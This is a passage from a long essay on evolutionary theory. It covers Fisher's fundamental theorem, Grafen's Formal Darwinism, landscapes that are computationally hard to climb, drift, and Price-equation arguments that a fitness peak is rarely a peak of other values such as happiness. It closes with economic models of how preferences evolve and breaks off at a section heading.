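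The biologist Alan Grafen defends Fisher's division in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018). He argues that selection works without foresight, so a measure of it should count what it does now and leave out later changes in what each genotype is worth. He also shows how much the total change depends on things other than selection. In one of his examples, three genotypes with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of a population. The partial change in the first generation is 0.0114 whether the organisms mate at random or fertilise themselves, but the total change is 0.0074 if they mate at random and 0.0220 if they fertilise themselves. If limited food or space keeps a population's size constant, the average individual always leaves one successor, so mean absolute fitness can't rise however well adapted the organisms become.

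The two camps would do the same calculations for the prisoner's dilemma. Grafen's partial change seems the better guide to why eyes and wings improved, but finding out whether a population reaches a peak requires the total change, which the theorem doesn't give. Gardner accepts that mean fitness may fall. He thinks population geneticists refuted only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species, and that we can still correctly predict the rise of selfishness by asking what benefits an individual.

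Some theorists still hope to find another quantity that selection never lowers. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) looks for one under weak, frequency-dependent selection. Such a result would matter here only if the quantity had a meaning of its own, as number of offspring or happiness does.

### Moran's two genes and populations at a minimum

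Mean fitness can also fall when every genotype's fitness is fixed. It does not fall in models with one gene if mating is random and genotypes differ only in survival. But Birch reports that in a two-gene model P. A. P. Moran constructed in 1964, mean fitness decreases over time and the population comes to rest far from any peak. Moran concluded that the landscape picture itself was mistaken.

Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring, causes the trouble. The two-gene landscape from the first section illustrates this and is much simpler than Moran's model. In that landscape, ab had a fitness of 1.0, AB had 1.2, and the mixed combinations Ab and aB had 0.9. Suppose that organisms carry one copy of each gene and that half the population is ab and half AB, so that mean fitness is 1.1. The AB organisms leave more offspring, but when an AB mates with an ab and the genes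 reshuffle freely, half of their young are Ab or aB. These less fit combinations make up about a quarter of the next generation, so mean fitness falls to 1.06.

Grafen attributes this loss to mating rather than selection. That is a fair defence of selection, but MAX-A still fails, because the population in Moran's model stays below the peak whatever the cause.

Frequency-dependent selection can even bring a population to a minimum of fitness. If finches live on an island where medium seeds are the most plentiful, and each beak size suits one size of seed, selection at first favours medium beaks. When nearly every bird has one, medium seeds run short, and a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak finds more to eat. Biologists call this an evolutionary branching point, because the population tends to split there, with one part evolving larger beaks and the other smaller ones. As Birch points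 out, populations with nearby traits converge on this point, even though every small change away from it is an improvement. The same could happen with temperament, if bold and cautious animals each did best when most others were in between.

### Formal Darwinism and the streetcar theory

Grafen has also tried to justify the ecologists' habit of treating an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. Birch examines this project, which Grafen calls Formal Darwinism, as a possible defence of MAX-C and MAX-D. The project connects a version of the Price equation, which describes gene frequencies, with an optimisation problem like those economists use to model consumers. The problem has a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximise, which is an individual's expected relative fitness.

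Grafen then proves four links between the two. If every individual has the best phenotype on the list, there is no "scope for selection", meaning that no heritable character, real or imaginary, is associated with fitness, and no "potential for positive selection", meaning that no phenotype on the list would spread if it appeared. Conversely, if there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best phenotype. If all individuals are equally far from the best, there is potential but no scope. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes in proportion to its association with fitness.

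The proofs assume that mutation is absent, inheritance is fair, and all individuals face the same problem. Grafen's 2002 version also excluded social interaction. A 2006 version allows it if the quantity maximised is inclusive fitness. Gardner explains that this change is needed because, when relatives interact, an animal may have many offspring because of help from its kin rather than its own actions. Inclusive fitness leaves out that help, so it counts only what is under the animal's control. Frequency dependence remains largely unsolved in this framework.

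Birch accepts the proofs but argues that they don't establish MAX-C, because a point with neither scope nor potential for selection is not the same as a stable equilibrium. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, people differ in fitness, so there is both scope and potential, yet the population stays there. A population made up entirely of AS people has neither, but it moves away from that point in the next generation. The links don't support MAX-D either, since they also hold when selection cycles, as it does in Sotala's bacteria.

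Peter Hammerstein's 1996 defence relies more on mutation. He writes that "an evolving population resembles a streetcar" that makes several temporary stops before it reaches a final one. Genetic details determine where the temporary stops are. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium, because no feasible mutant can do better there.

The sickle-cell equilibrium would keep the population below the highest fitness only until a better form of the gene arose and spread. Suppose a mutation creates a third form, R, and anyone with at least one copy resists malaria without anaemia and has a fitness of 1. The population's mean fitness is 0.911, so R starts with an advantage of nearly 10 per cent. Haldane's rule gives a single copy a little less than a one in five chance of escaping early loss, but if the mutation recurs often enough, R will eventually spread until practically everyone has the highest fitness.

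This takes time, and conditions have to stay the same meanwhile. If people drain the swamps before R appears, malaria disappears and R has no advantage. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who obtained related results, explicitly require that the selection acting on the trait not change during the slow passage from one genetic equilibrium to the next. If a conflict has only recently begun, as in a newly colonised habitat, they expect the population to be near a short-term equilibrium instead. We can't tell from theory whether a given trait had long enough, because that depends on its history.

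Gardner defends a weaker claim, that organisms look designed to maximise fitness but don't necessarily succeed. He treats the assumption of optimality as a research method. Biologists work out what the best behaviour would be, compare it with what animals do, and usually learn something from the mismatch. This is a good reason to assume optimality in research, but not to believe that a particular trait is optimal before anyone has checked. Birch recommends starting from traits that do seem close to optimal and asking what special conditions in their past made that possible. Anyone who claims that a human want sits at a peak would need to describe such conditions for that want.

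### Whether there is time to reach a peak

If the environment stays constant and each genotype has a fixed fitness, the landscape picture applies. Sewall Wright assumed that a population would easily reach the nearest peak. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, questions this using the mathematics of computation. In his basic model, mutations are rare enough for each improvement to spread through the whole population before the next arises, so the population climbs one gene at a time.

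On a smooth landscape, each gene has one form that is best whatever the other genes are, so a population with *n* genes reaches the only peak in at most *n* steps. Reaching the highest peak is harder when a mutation can help or harm depending on the other genes. The invented landscape below has three genes, each with a form 0 and a form 1.

| Genotype | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
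|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The only peak is 100, and a population at 000 can reach it with a single mutation in the first gene. But if the third gene mutates first, the population may go through all eight genotypes in the order shown, with fitness rising at every step. This construction, called a Klee–Minty cube, works for any number of genes. With 20 genes, the shortest route from the all-zero genotype to the peak has one step and the longest has 1,048,575.

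A population would be unlikely to take the longest route, so Kaznatcheev adapts a theorem about populations that take a random available improvement at each step. On some landscapes with a single peak, a random climb almost certainly takes at least e^(c∛n) steps, where *c* is a positive constant, even though every genotype has an uphill route to the peak of at most *n* steps. As *n* grows, e^(c∛n) eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

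On other landscapes no short route exists. In the NK model, each of *n* genes contributes to fitness by an amount that depends on its own form and the forms of *K* other genes. Kaznatcheev shows that once *K* is 2 or more, there are landscapes and starting points from which every uphill route takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where *c* is a positive constant. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs such a landscape with sparse interactions, using a chain of genes that interact within overlapping groups of no more than four. But when genes interact only in pairs and the pairs form no loops, no climb takes more than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes.

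All of these results are proved, but they apply only to populations that move uphill one gene at a time. Real populations also recombine, drift downhill and sometimes acquire two mutations at once. To cover those processes, Kaznatcheev relies on a conjecture about a class of problems called PLS, for "polynomial local search". In a PLS problem, a computer can quickly produce a first candidate solution, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The conjecture, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, is that some PLS problems have no quick method for finding even a local maximum. Finding a peak in the NK model with *K* = 2 is as hard as any problem in the class. If the conjecture is true, no evolutionary process, known or unknown, can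 quickly find a local peak on every such landscape. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, which summarises Kaznatcheev's later paper in *Genetics*, describes this as turning the mountain into a maze.

The theorems show that hard landscapes exist, but they don't establish how common they are in nature. Kaznatcheev cited a dozen studies that had methodically tested combinations of mutations. Half of them covered only four or five genes, too few to tell an easy landscape from a hard one. Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, describes a large intermediate class of landscapes in which the best form of each gene depends only on genes that come before it in some ordering. On these landscapes, a random climb finds the peak quickly, although a climb that always takes the steepest step can need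 exponentially many steps. However, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, calculate that on many landscapes the time a population needs grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even where broad slopes lead upwards.

Bacteria in a constant laboratory environment were still improving after 50,000 generations, as one would expect on a hard landscape. But as Kaznatcheev acknowledges, they might instead be moving from one easily found peak to the next. Improvements also tend to become smaller as a population climbs, so its fitness can come close to that of a peak without reaching it. The results therefore count more against the exact claim that evolved creatures sit at a local maximum of fitness than against the looser claim that they are well adapted.

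### Drift and moving optima

Chance also limits what selection can do. Gene frequencies change at random from one generation to the next, and this process, called genetic drift, is stronger in smaller populations. In 1962 Motoo Kimura published a formula for the probability that a new mutation eventually takes over a population. For *N* organisms with one copy of each gene, and a mutation that changes fitness by a small proportion *s*, the probability is approximately (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)). The table applies this formula to mutations that raise or lower fitness by one part in ten thousand.

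| Population size | Helpful mutation takes over | Mutation with no effect takes over | Harmful mutation takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.10 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | almost never |

In the large population, selection clearly favors the helpful mutation over the harmful one. In the small one, if both kinds arise equally often, nine harmful mutations take over for every eleven helpful ones. Near a peak, harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones, so a small population moves back down until the slope is steep enough for selection to stop the decline. Biologists call this limit the drift barrier. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than about 1/*N*. If worrying slightly less about one's standing would have raised fitness by one part in ten thousand, selection would hardly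 have acted on it in a population of a few thousand people. Drift can occasionally help, as Wright thought, by carrying a small population across a valley to the foot of a higher peak.

Finally, the peak may move. Suppose the best thickness of an animal's fur increases by 1 unit every generation as the climate cools, and selection closes a tenth of the gap between the average animal and the optimum each generation. The gap then settles at 10 units, because each generation selection removes 1 unit and the cooling adds 1. The population evolves as fast as its optimum moves but never reaches it. If the climate cools a tenth as fast, the gap is only 1 unit. If it cools fast enough, the animals become so badly adapted that they die out before the gap settles. A population can also move its own optimum, as the defectors did by changing which behaviour was advantageous.

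A sudden change leaves a gap that closes gradually. At the same rate of a tenth per generation, closing nine tenths of the gap takes about 22 generations, which is more than 500 years for humans. Cheap sugar has been available for much less time.

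## Mathematical argument: why a peak of fitness is rarely a peak of another value set

Suppose a population has escaped all the difficulties that Birch and others describe and reached a peak of fitness. Let *F* be fitness and *V* be some other function, such as happiness or honesty, that someone chose without looking at where the population ended up. Unless *V* is tied to *F* in some special way, the peak of *F* will almost never be a peak of *V* too.

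### When selection raises V

In 1970 George Price published an equation for the change in any average over one generation:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *z* is some property of the individual, and a bar marks a population average. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages. It is positive if individuals with more of the property tend to have more offspring. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an individual's offspring and the individual itself, and E means the average over the population. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that *z* can be anything measurable, so we can replace it with *V*.

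Take four people whose honesty somebody has scored out of ten. The numbers are invented, and each child has one parent.

| Person | Offspring | Honesty | Offspring × honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 9.5 |

The covariance is 9.5 − 2 × 6, or −2.5. If children inherit their parent's honesty exactly, the last term of the equation is zero, and mean honesty changes by −2.5 / 2 = −1.25, from 6 to 4.75. Averaging the eight children's scores gives the same answer, since one scores 9, one scores 7, two score 5 and four score 3. If the honesty scores had been reversed, with D the most honest, the mean would have risen by 1.25.

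So selection raises the average of *V* only if *V* covaries positively with fitness. Fitness itself meets this condition whenever it varies, because its covariance with itself is its variance, and Frank treats Fisher's theorem as this special case. He also shows that the change in any *z* due to selection equals the slope of *z* on fitness, multiplied by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. In the example, honesty is 5/3 of a point lower for each extra child, and the variance divided by the mean is 0.75, which again gives a fall of 1.25. The theory of selection doesn't determine whether the slope is positive or negative.

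The last term covers everything besides selection. If parents teach well enough that each child ends up 1.5 points more honest than its parent, mean honesty rises from 6 to 6.25, even though selection still subtracts 1.25. Inheritance also matters to the first term, the covariance, in which *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* includes only the heritable part of a trait. If A was honest purely because of an accident in her childhood, her small family has no effect on the honesty of later generations.

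Critics have called the equation a tautology. Frank accepts that it is an identity, but thinks it useful to separate the part due to selection from the rest. Here it helps that the equation is an identity, because the condition on *V* then holds in every population and not just in some model. But we can't work out from the equation whether honest people have more children. That has to be measured, which is hard to do in the wild, and the answer may change from one generation to the next. *The 'algebra of evolution'* applies the equation to body mass in a wild bird population, but covers only one episode of selection, since a forecast for the next generation needs each bird's fitness over its whole life.

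The classic equation also deals only with averages. It doesn't apply to a *V* that ranks populations by, say, the gap between their happiest and unhappiest members, but *The generalized Price equation* (2020) extends the method to most other population statistics.

If every individual at the peak of *F* has the same fitness, the covariance of fitness with every *V* is zero, so selection stops changing *V*. Whether *V* is then at a maximum depends on the shape of *V* around that point.

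### A small step away from the peak

Suppose that people vary in two traits, caution (*x*) and generosity (*y*), and that

F = 10 − (x − 3)² − (y − 1)²

V = 10 − (x − 4)² − (y − 5)²

These are toy functions that describe no real population. *F* is a growth rate, and *V* might be the happiness of a person's neighbours. *F* has its peak at *x* = 3, *y* = 1, and *V* has its peak at *x* = 4, *y* = 5. At the fitness peak, *F* is 10 and *V* is −7. If a person there becomes more generous by 0.1, *F* drops to 9.99 and *V* climbs to −6.21, so a loss of 0.01 in fitness brings a gain of 0.79 in *V*. Other steps in the same direction give these figures:

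| Step in generosity | Fitness lost | V gained | V gained per unit of fitness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0799 | 799 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 79 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Smaller steps lose less fitness for each unit of *V* gained. Fitness is level at the top of a smooth peak, so the loss over a short step is roughly proportional to the square of the step's length (a second-order loss). *V* still slopes at that point, so its gain is roughly proportional to the length itself (a first-order gain). A step one tenth as long gains about a tenth as much *V* but loses only about a hundredth as much fitness.

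Economists use the same reasoning about firms. A firm that sets a slightly wrong price loses very little profit, because profit is nearly level around the best price. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* uses a model of competitive markets to show that policies with only a second-order cost to firms can still cause first-order changes in output and employment. Profit corresponds to *F* here and employment to *V*.

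The fitness peak is also a peak of *V* only if *V* is level there in every direction. With two traits, caution and generosity, that requires two coincidences, and each further trait requires another. Pahujani and Krug (2025) recount in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* that R. A. Fisher made a similar point against Sewall Wright's picture of many peaks. The more dimensions there are, the more conditions a genotype has to satisfy to be a maximum, so most genotypes are not maxima.

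A population that starts at the peak of *V* moves away from it if the fitness peak is elsewhere. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* gives a formula for how a population's average moves when fitness has this quadratic shape. The formula contains the slope and curvature of *F* and the spread of the population, but not *V*. Suppose the two traits start uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the average person starts at *x* = 4, *y* = 5. By time *t*, the average has moved a fraction 2*t* / (1 + 2*t*) of the way to the fitness peak, which is two thirds at *t* = 1 and 95 per cent at *t* = 10. The average person's *V* falls from 10 towards −7.

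Small steps reduce fitness so little that selection hardly prevents them either. If *F* is a growth rate per generation, a step of 0.01 lowers it by one part in ten thousand, so chance outweighs selection in a population of a few thousand. Such a population will drift around near its fitness peak and *V* will vary as it does, though a small step is as likely to lower *V* as to raise it.

Real peaks may be less smooth. *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff* models traits whose fitness falls much faster on one side of the best value than on the other, such as litter size in guinea pigs and the shape of the human airways. As an invented example, suppose that fitness equals a trait's value up to 10 and is zero above 10, and that development overshoots or undershoots its target by 1 with equal probability. A genotype with a target of 10 has an average fitness of (9 + 0) / 2 = 4.5, while one with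 a target of 9 averages (8 + 10) / 2 = 9. Selection therefore favours a target of 9, even though a trait value of 10 gives the highest fitness.

A step away from a sharp fitness peak lowers fitness more than the same step from a smooth one, but it can still raise *V*. If fitness in the first example fell by 5 for each unit of change in generosity in either direction, a step of 0.1 would lower fitness by 0.5 instead of 0.01, and *V* would still rise by 0.79. *F* must therefore be smooth for the argument that small improvements in *V* reduce fitness only slightly, but the fitness peak is not a peak of *V* as long as *V* has a nonzero slope there.

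### Counting neighbours

Genes come in distinct forms, so a version of the argument without slopes is useful. Suppose that a genotype has *n* neighbours, each one small change away, and that *V* scores each genotype at random, independently of fitness and of the other scores. Each of these *n* + 1 genotypes is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the original genotype is a local maximum of *V* is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance is the same if the genotype is a peak of fitness, because *V* is unrelated to fitness.

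*Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2014) credits the result to Kauffman and Levin in 1987. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) explains that only their rank order matters. With 100 genes that each have two forms, a genotype has 100 neighbours, so its chance of being a local peak is 1 in 101. In a stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long, each letter can change to any of three others, which gives 3,000 neighbours and a chance of 1 in 3,001.

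Peaks of *V* are still plentiful. With only 20 genes, each with two forms, there are 1,048,576 genotypes, and about 50,000 of them are peaks of a random *V*. Pahujani and Krug think this partly settles the dispute between Wright and Fisher, since peaks can be very numerous and still make up a tiny share of all genotypes. For the same reason, a peak of *V* nearby is no evidence that an evolved population is on it.

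*Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) uses a stricter definition of a maximum that allows several genes to change at once. If one or two of the 100 genes may change at a time, a genotype has 5,050 neighbours, and the chance that it is at a local maximum of *V* falls to 1 in 5,051. An agent that can alter itself in more ways is less likely to be at a local maximum of *V*, which is one reason the argument is relevant to human enhancement.

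No realistic *V* is completely random, of course. Pahujani and Krug call it bizarre to suppose that every mutation replaces an organism's fitness with an unrelated number, and the same goes for happiness. But a smoother *V* usually has fewer peaks. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) shows that in a broad class of models, the expected number of peaks falls steadily as a mutation's effect comes to depend less on the other genes. At the smooth extreme, each gene has one form that is better for *V* whatever the others are. With 20 genes *V* then has a single peak, and a genotype chosen without regard to *V* has about one chance in a million of being on it, compared with 1 in 21 for the random *V*. (An artificial *V* can go the other way. If it scores 1 when the number of capital letters in a genotype is even and 0 when it is odd,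 half of all genotypes are peaks.)

*Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* examines the Rough Mount Fuji model, which lies between these extremes. The model lowers a genotype's score by *c* for each gene that differs from an ideal combination, then adds a random number. Suppose there are 100 genes, *c* is 3, and the random number follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail.

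| Genes that differ from V's ideal | Chance of being a peak of V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 206 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,008 |

Even a genotype that matches the ideal in 90 of 100 genes is less likely to be a peak than it would be under the random *V*, because ten of its neighbours are closer to the ideal.

### When the two peaks coincide

If *V* rises whenever fitness rises and falls whenever fitness falls, the two functions have the same peaks. The logarithm of fitness is a trivial example. A less trivial one is a trait like running speed, if fitness depends only on that trait and always increases with it. Pahujani and Krug show that if each gene adds a fixed amount to such a trait, speed and fitness share a single peak. For a particular fitness peak to also be a peak of *V*, it is enough that none of the available changes raises *V*. This can be checked one neighbour at a time. If *V*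 falls along with fitness for 99 of 100 available changes but rises for the last, the fitness peak is not a peak of *V*.

It is easy to misjudge which functions go along with fitness. Binding to human cells is part of how the coronavirus reproduces, but the strength of that binding was a poor guide to fitness in the evolution of the Omicron BA.1 variant. Fifteen mutations separate Omicron BA.1's spike protein from that of the original Wuhan virus. In a study that Pahujani and Krug describe, none of the 15! direct routes from the Wuhan protein to the Omicron one (about 1.3 trillion) increased binding at every step. The study's researchers interpreted this to mean that Omicron spread because it got past people's immune defences.

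Wang and Dai (2019), in *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes*, measured how often related landscapes share peaks. They generated 1,000 pairs of artificial landscapes with 12 genes, each with two forms. The second landscape in each pair kept some genes' fitness contributions and reversed the sign of the rest. The landscapes were meant to represent two environments, but we can read the second as *V*. The proportion of shared peaks grew with the number of contributions kept, and below a certain number there were none. All the peaks coincided only when the two landscapes were identical. At a given level of similarity, more rugged landscapes shared a larger proportion of their peaks, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

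A shared constraint can also make the peaks coincide. Sharper eyes might help an animal both find food and enjoy the view, until physics allows no further sharpening. If no other change is available, the animal is at a maximum of both. But the peaks can differ when the constraint leaves some choice. Suppose a bird divides 10 hours a day between feeding for *x* hours and tending its young for *y* hours. Its fitness is *x* × *y*, and *V* is *x* × *y*². Both increase with more of either activity, so the 10-hour limit constrains both. Fitness is highest at 5 hours of each, where *V* is 125. Moving six minutes from feeding to tending the young lowers fitness only from 25 to 24.99 but raises *V* to about 127.4. A shared constraint therefore guarantees a shared peak only if it blocks every change that would raise *V*.

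If *V* is flat around an agent, no small change raises it, so the agent is at a local maximum by definition. Suppose *V* is 1 for animals that can learn a language and 0 for the rest. Almost any healthy adult human is at a maximum, but so is someone slightly more anxious or less generous, and so is a snail, since its neighbours all score 0 too. We can test for this by checking whether an agent's neighbours are all at local maxima as well. If they are, we learn nothing about where selection brought the population from the fact that the agent is at one.

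The remaining exception is a *V* derived from the evolved agent, such as "whatever humans in fact value". The matching rule in the first section was a crude case. A less obvious case lets an agent's standards change along with the agent. If a generous woman judges by generous standards and a mean woman by mean ones, each will come out best by her own standards. A real test must hold one woman's standards fixed and use them to score alternative versions of her. She may then prefer a slightly more generous version of herself, because selection acted on her fitness and not on her satisfaction with her own character. Whether *V* could be a moral truth that doesn't depend on any agent's standards is a question for philosophers.

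Claiming instead that an evolved agent is at a joint optimum of *F* and *V* gives no reason to favour *V* over any other value set. In optimisation with several goals, a Pareto local optimum is a point from which no small change improves one goal without making another worse. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2012) studies how the number of such points depends on the correlation between the goals. If every small change from a fitness peak lowers fitness, the peak is automatically a Pareto local optimum of fitness and any *V*, even if *V* is total misery.

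### Traits that do not affect fitness

Selection removes variants that leave fewer copies and keeps the rest, whatever their other traits. Suppose the toy model has a third trait, a taste for music (*m*), that affects *V* but not *F*. The fitness peak is then a line of points with *x* = 3, *y* = 1 and any value of *m*. Fitness is flat along this line, and *Percolation on fitness landscapes* lists the flat landscape as one of three standard cases, alongside the rugged and single-peaked ones.

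Chance determines where on the line a population ends up. A mutation that makes people enjoy music more is no more likely to take over than one that makes them enjoy it less, as long as neither affects fitness. Suppose that 20 genes affect *V* but not fitness, that each has one form better for *V*, and that mutation produces both forms equally often. After a long time, we should expect the population to have about ten of the better forms. The chance of having all 20 is about one in a million, and the chance of having between 6 and 14 is about 96 per cent. So *V* is very unlikely to be at a peak, and it is also unlikely to be near its minimum.

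A trait can have no effect on fitness and still change through selection. A taste for music might spread because the gene behind it also improves hearing. Sober would call this selection of the taste but not selection for it. It still counts as selection under the Price equation, which requires only that the trait covary with fitness, not that it cause anyone to have more children. Similarly, honesty may have had no effect on family size in the first example. D may have had four children because she was healthy, and also happened to be dishonest.

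### How far below the peak

An agent can score very well on *V* without being at a peak of *V*. Suppose we move the peak of *V* in the toy model to *x* = 3.1, *y* = 1.2. At the fitness peak, *V* is now 9.95 out of a possible 10. A step of 0.1 in generosity still raises *V* by 0.03, so the agent is not at a local maximum, but the shortfall is small. The gradient argument refutes the exact claim in both versions of the model, but it doesn't measure how far the agent falls short.

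Conversely, a local peak need not be high. According to *Fitness landscapes and evolution*, a typical local peak on a random landscape with *n* neighbours per genotype scores higher than about 1 − 1/*n* of all genotypes. With 100 genes that each have two forms, that is about 99 per cent of genotypes. But there are about 10³⁰ genotypes, so about 10²⁸ score higher than the peak.

The expected *V* of such a fitness peak depends on the correlation between *F* and *V* across genotypes. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, a peak fitter than 99 per cent of genotypes is about 2.33 standard deviations above average fitness. Its expected *V* is above average by 2.33 times the correlation, also in standard deviations.

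| Correlation between F and V | Expected V, in standard deviations from average | Share of genotypes with a lower V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | +1.2 | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −1.2 | 12% |

If fitness and *V* have a strong positive correlation, selection for fitness will usually produce something good by *V*, though not necessarily the best within reach. If they are uncorrelated, the expected result is average by *V*, and if the correlation is negative, it is poor. Wang and Dai found that a strong correlation also makes a shared peak more likely in a rugged landscape, and that once two landscapes were similar enough, the shared peaks were fitter on average than the peaks in general.

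The table assumes that the correlation is the same at the peak as elsewhere, which is doubtful. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that optima often lie at extremes, where concepts that usually go together tend to diverge. Food is a plausible example. Among starving animals, more food improves both fitness and comfort, so the two correlate strongly across a range that includes starvation. Once the animals are well fed, the changes that still raise fitness may be ones that reduce comfort, such as waking at every sound. As a population climbs, it uses up the changes that improve both fitness and *V*, so a correlation measured lower down will overstate how well the peak scores on *V*.

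Measurements on real organisms also give reason for caution about assuming that a correlation in one setting will hold in another. *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity* (Manivannan and Ogbunugafor, 2026) compared 12 datasets in which the same genotypes had been scored in more than one way. In one, 16 genotypes of a malaria parasite grew in ten concentrations of a drug. In another, mutants of a tobacco enzyme had a separate score for each of four kinds of product. The effects of mutations, the interactions between genes and the overall shape of the landscape all changed appreciably between conditions, in ways specific to each system. If changing a drug's dose can alter how mutations affect a parasite's fitness, a correlation between fitness and happiness in the ancestral environment may not hold in a modern city.

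A fitness peak may be a reasonable place to start deliberately improving *V*, even if *V* is low there. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) examined artificial landscapes with several goals and found that most of the best compromises could be reached from a peak of a single goal, more so when the goals were more correlated. But a search for compromises scores candidates by both *F* and *V*, whereas natural selection acts only on *F*.

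## Economic models of how preferences evolve

Even if selection did bring an agent's wants to a peak of fitness, most of the economic models that can test the question find that the want that gives it the most fitness is not the want for descendants itself.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach, a way to work out which preferences selection favours. The modeller gives each agent a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent likes them, and each agent does whatever scores highest. Their actions determine how many offspring they have, and the preferences of those with the most offspring become more common. Selection acts on preferences only through the behaviour they cause, so the modeller can include agents who like things that have nothing to do with offspring and see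 whether those preferences spread.

In most of these models, the modeller calculates which preferences lead to the most offspring, or which ones no rare alternative could displace, and assumes that selection ends there, without modelling the generations in between. These preferences would be at a fitness peak, but whether a real population would reach it depends on the genetic obstacles that Birch, Kaznatcheev and others describe.

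### Why a poorly informed agent likes food

If an animal faced the same choice in every generation, selection could fix the right response. But an animal looking for fruit meets combinations of trees, weather and dangers that none of its ancestors met. Arthur Robson and, before him, Ken Binmore therefore described utility as a way for nature to delegate choice. Inheritance fixes what the animal finds rewarding, and the animal uses what it can see to decide how to get it. The metaphor of delegation means that when circumstances vary, animals with inherited rewards and flexible behaviour leave more offspring than animals with inherited actions.

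Robson argued in 2001 that an animal rewarded only for producing descendants would learn too slowly, because it has so few of them to learn from. Suppose that one diet gives each child a 60 per cent chance of surviving and another gives 50 per cent, and that a mother raises five children on each. The better diet produces more survivors only about half the time. The worse diet produces more about a quarter of the time, and otherwise the two tie. A mother who likes the taste of certain nutrients gets feedback at every meal, so she can learn faster.

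Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different reason, which applies even to an animal that never learns. In their model, an animal finds some food and either eats it or passes it up. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is *p* if the animal eats and *q* if it doesn't, and the animal has an estimate of each. Success is worth 1 to the animal and the act of eating is worth *y*, so it eats if

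y + estimate of p > estimate of q

If *y* is zero, the animal wants only to reproduce and treats food as a means to that. In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows its exact value. The true *q* is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of *q* is a random number between 0 and 1, so it tends to overrate its chances without food. Success is then highest when *y* is 1/3. The table compares this animal with one that judges both chances correctly.

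| | Wants only to reproduce (y = 0) | Also likes food (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges both chances correctly | 55.6% succeed | 50.0% succeed |
| Misjudges the chance without food | 50.0% succeed | 52.5% succeed |

A liking for food helps a badly informed animal but harms a well-informed one, because it makes that animal eat at every opportunity, however dangerous. Samuelson and Swinkels prove a general version of this. Wanting only to reproduce is best if, whenever the animal judges two options equal, they are equally good on average. Except by coincidence, this happens only if the animal uses the evidence flawlessly. When the options are not equally good on average, the best *y* corrects the animal's mistake in close calls.

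The strength of a fitness-optimal want therefore doesn't measure its object's value. Suppose the true advantage of eating is 0.1 plus half of the animal's estimate. When the animal estimates 0.6, the truth is 0.4, so it overrates food. But when it estimates −0.2, the truth is zero, so an animal with no liking for food would wrongly refuse it whenever its estimate fell between −0.2 and 0. The best liking for food, *y*, is 0.2, even if the animal overrates food on most days. If the truth were 0.1 plus only a tenth of the estimate, the best *y* would be 1, and eating would matter to the animal as much as success. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the urge to blink is like this, since we rarely have reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea. At the other extreme, an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

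The argument assumes that the animal uses one rule for turning evidence into estimates in every situation. If selection could supply the right rule for each, an animal that wanted only descendants would do best. Samuelson and Swinkels reply that a mutation can easily make carrots taste a little better, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on pregnancy would take a vast number of mutations. Larger brains also make childbirth more dangerous. This is plausible, but the model assumes the limit on information and doesn't derive it. One can also explain almost any taste by supposing that our ancestors made a matching mistake, so testing the explanation requires separate evidence of what they misjudged. (Researchers have also evolved reward functions in simulated agents, where they can set the limits themselves.)

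### Temptation as a fitness-optimal want

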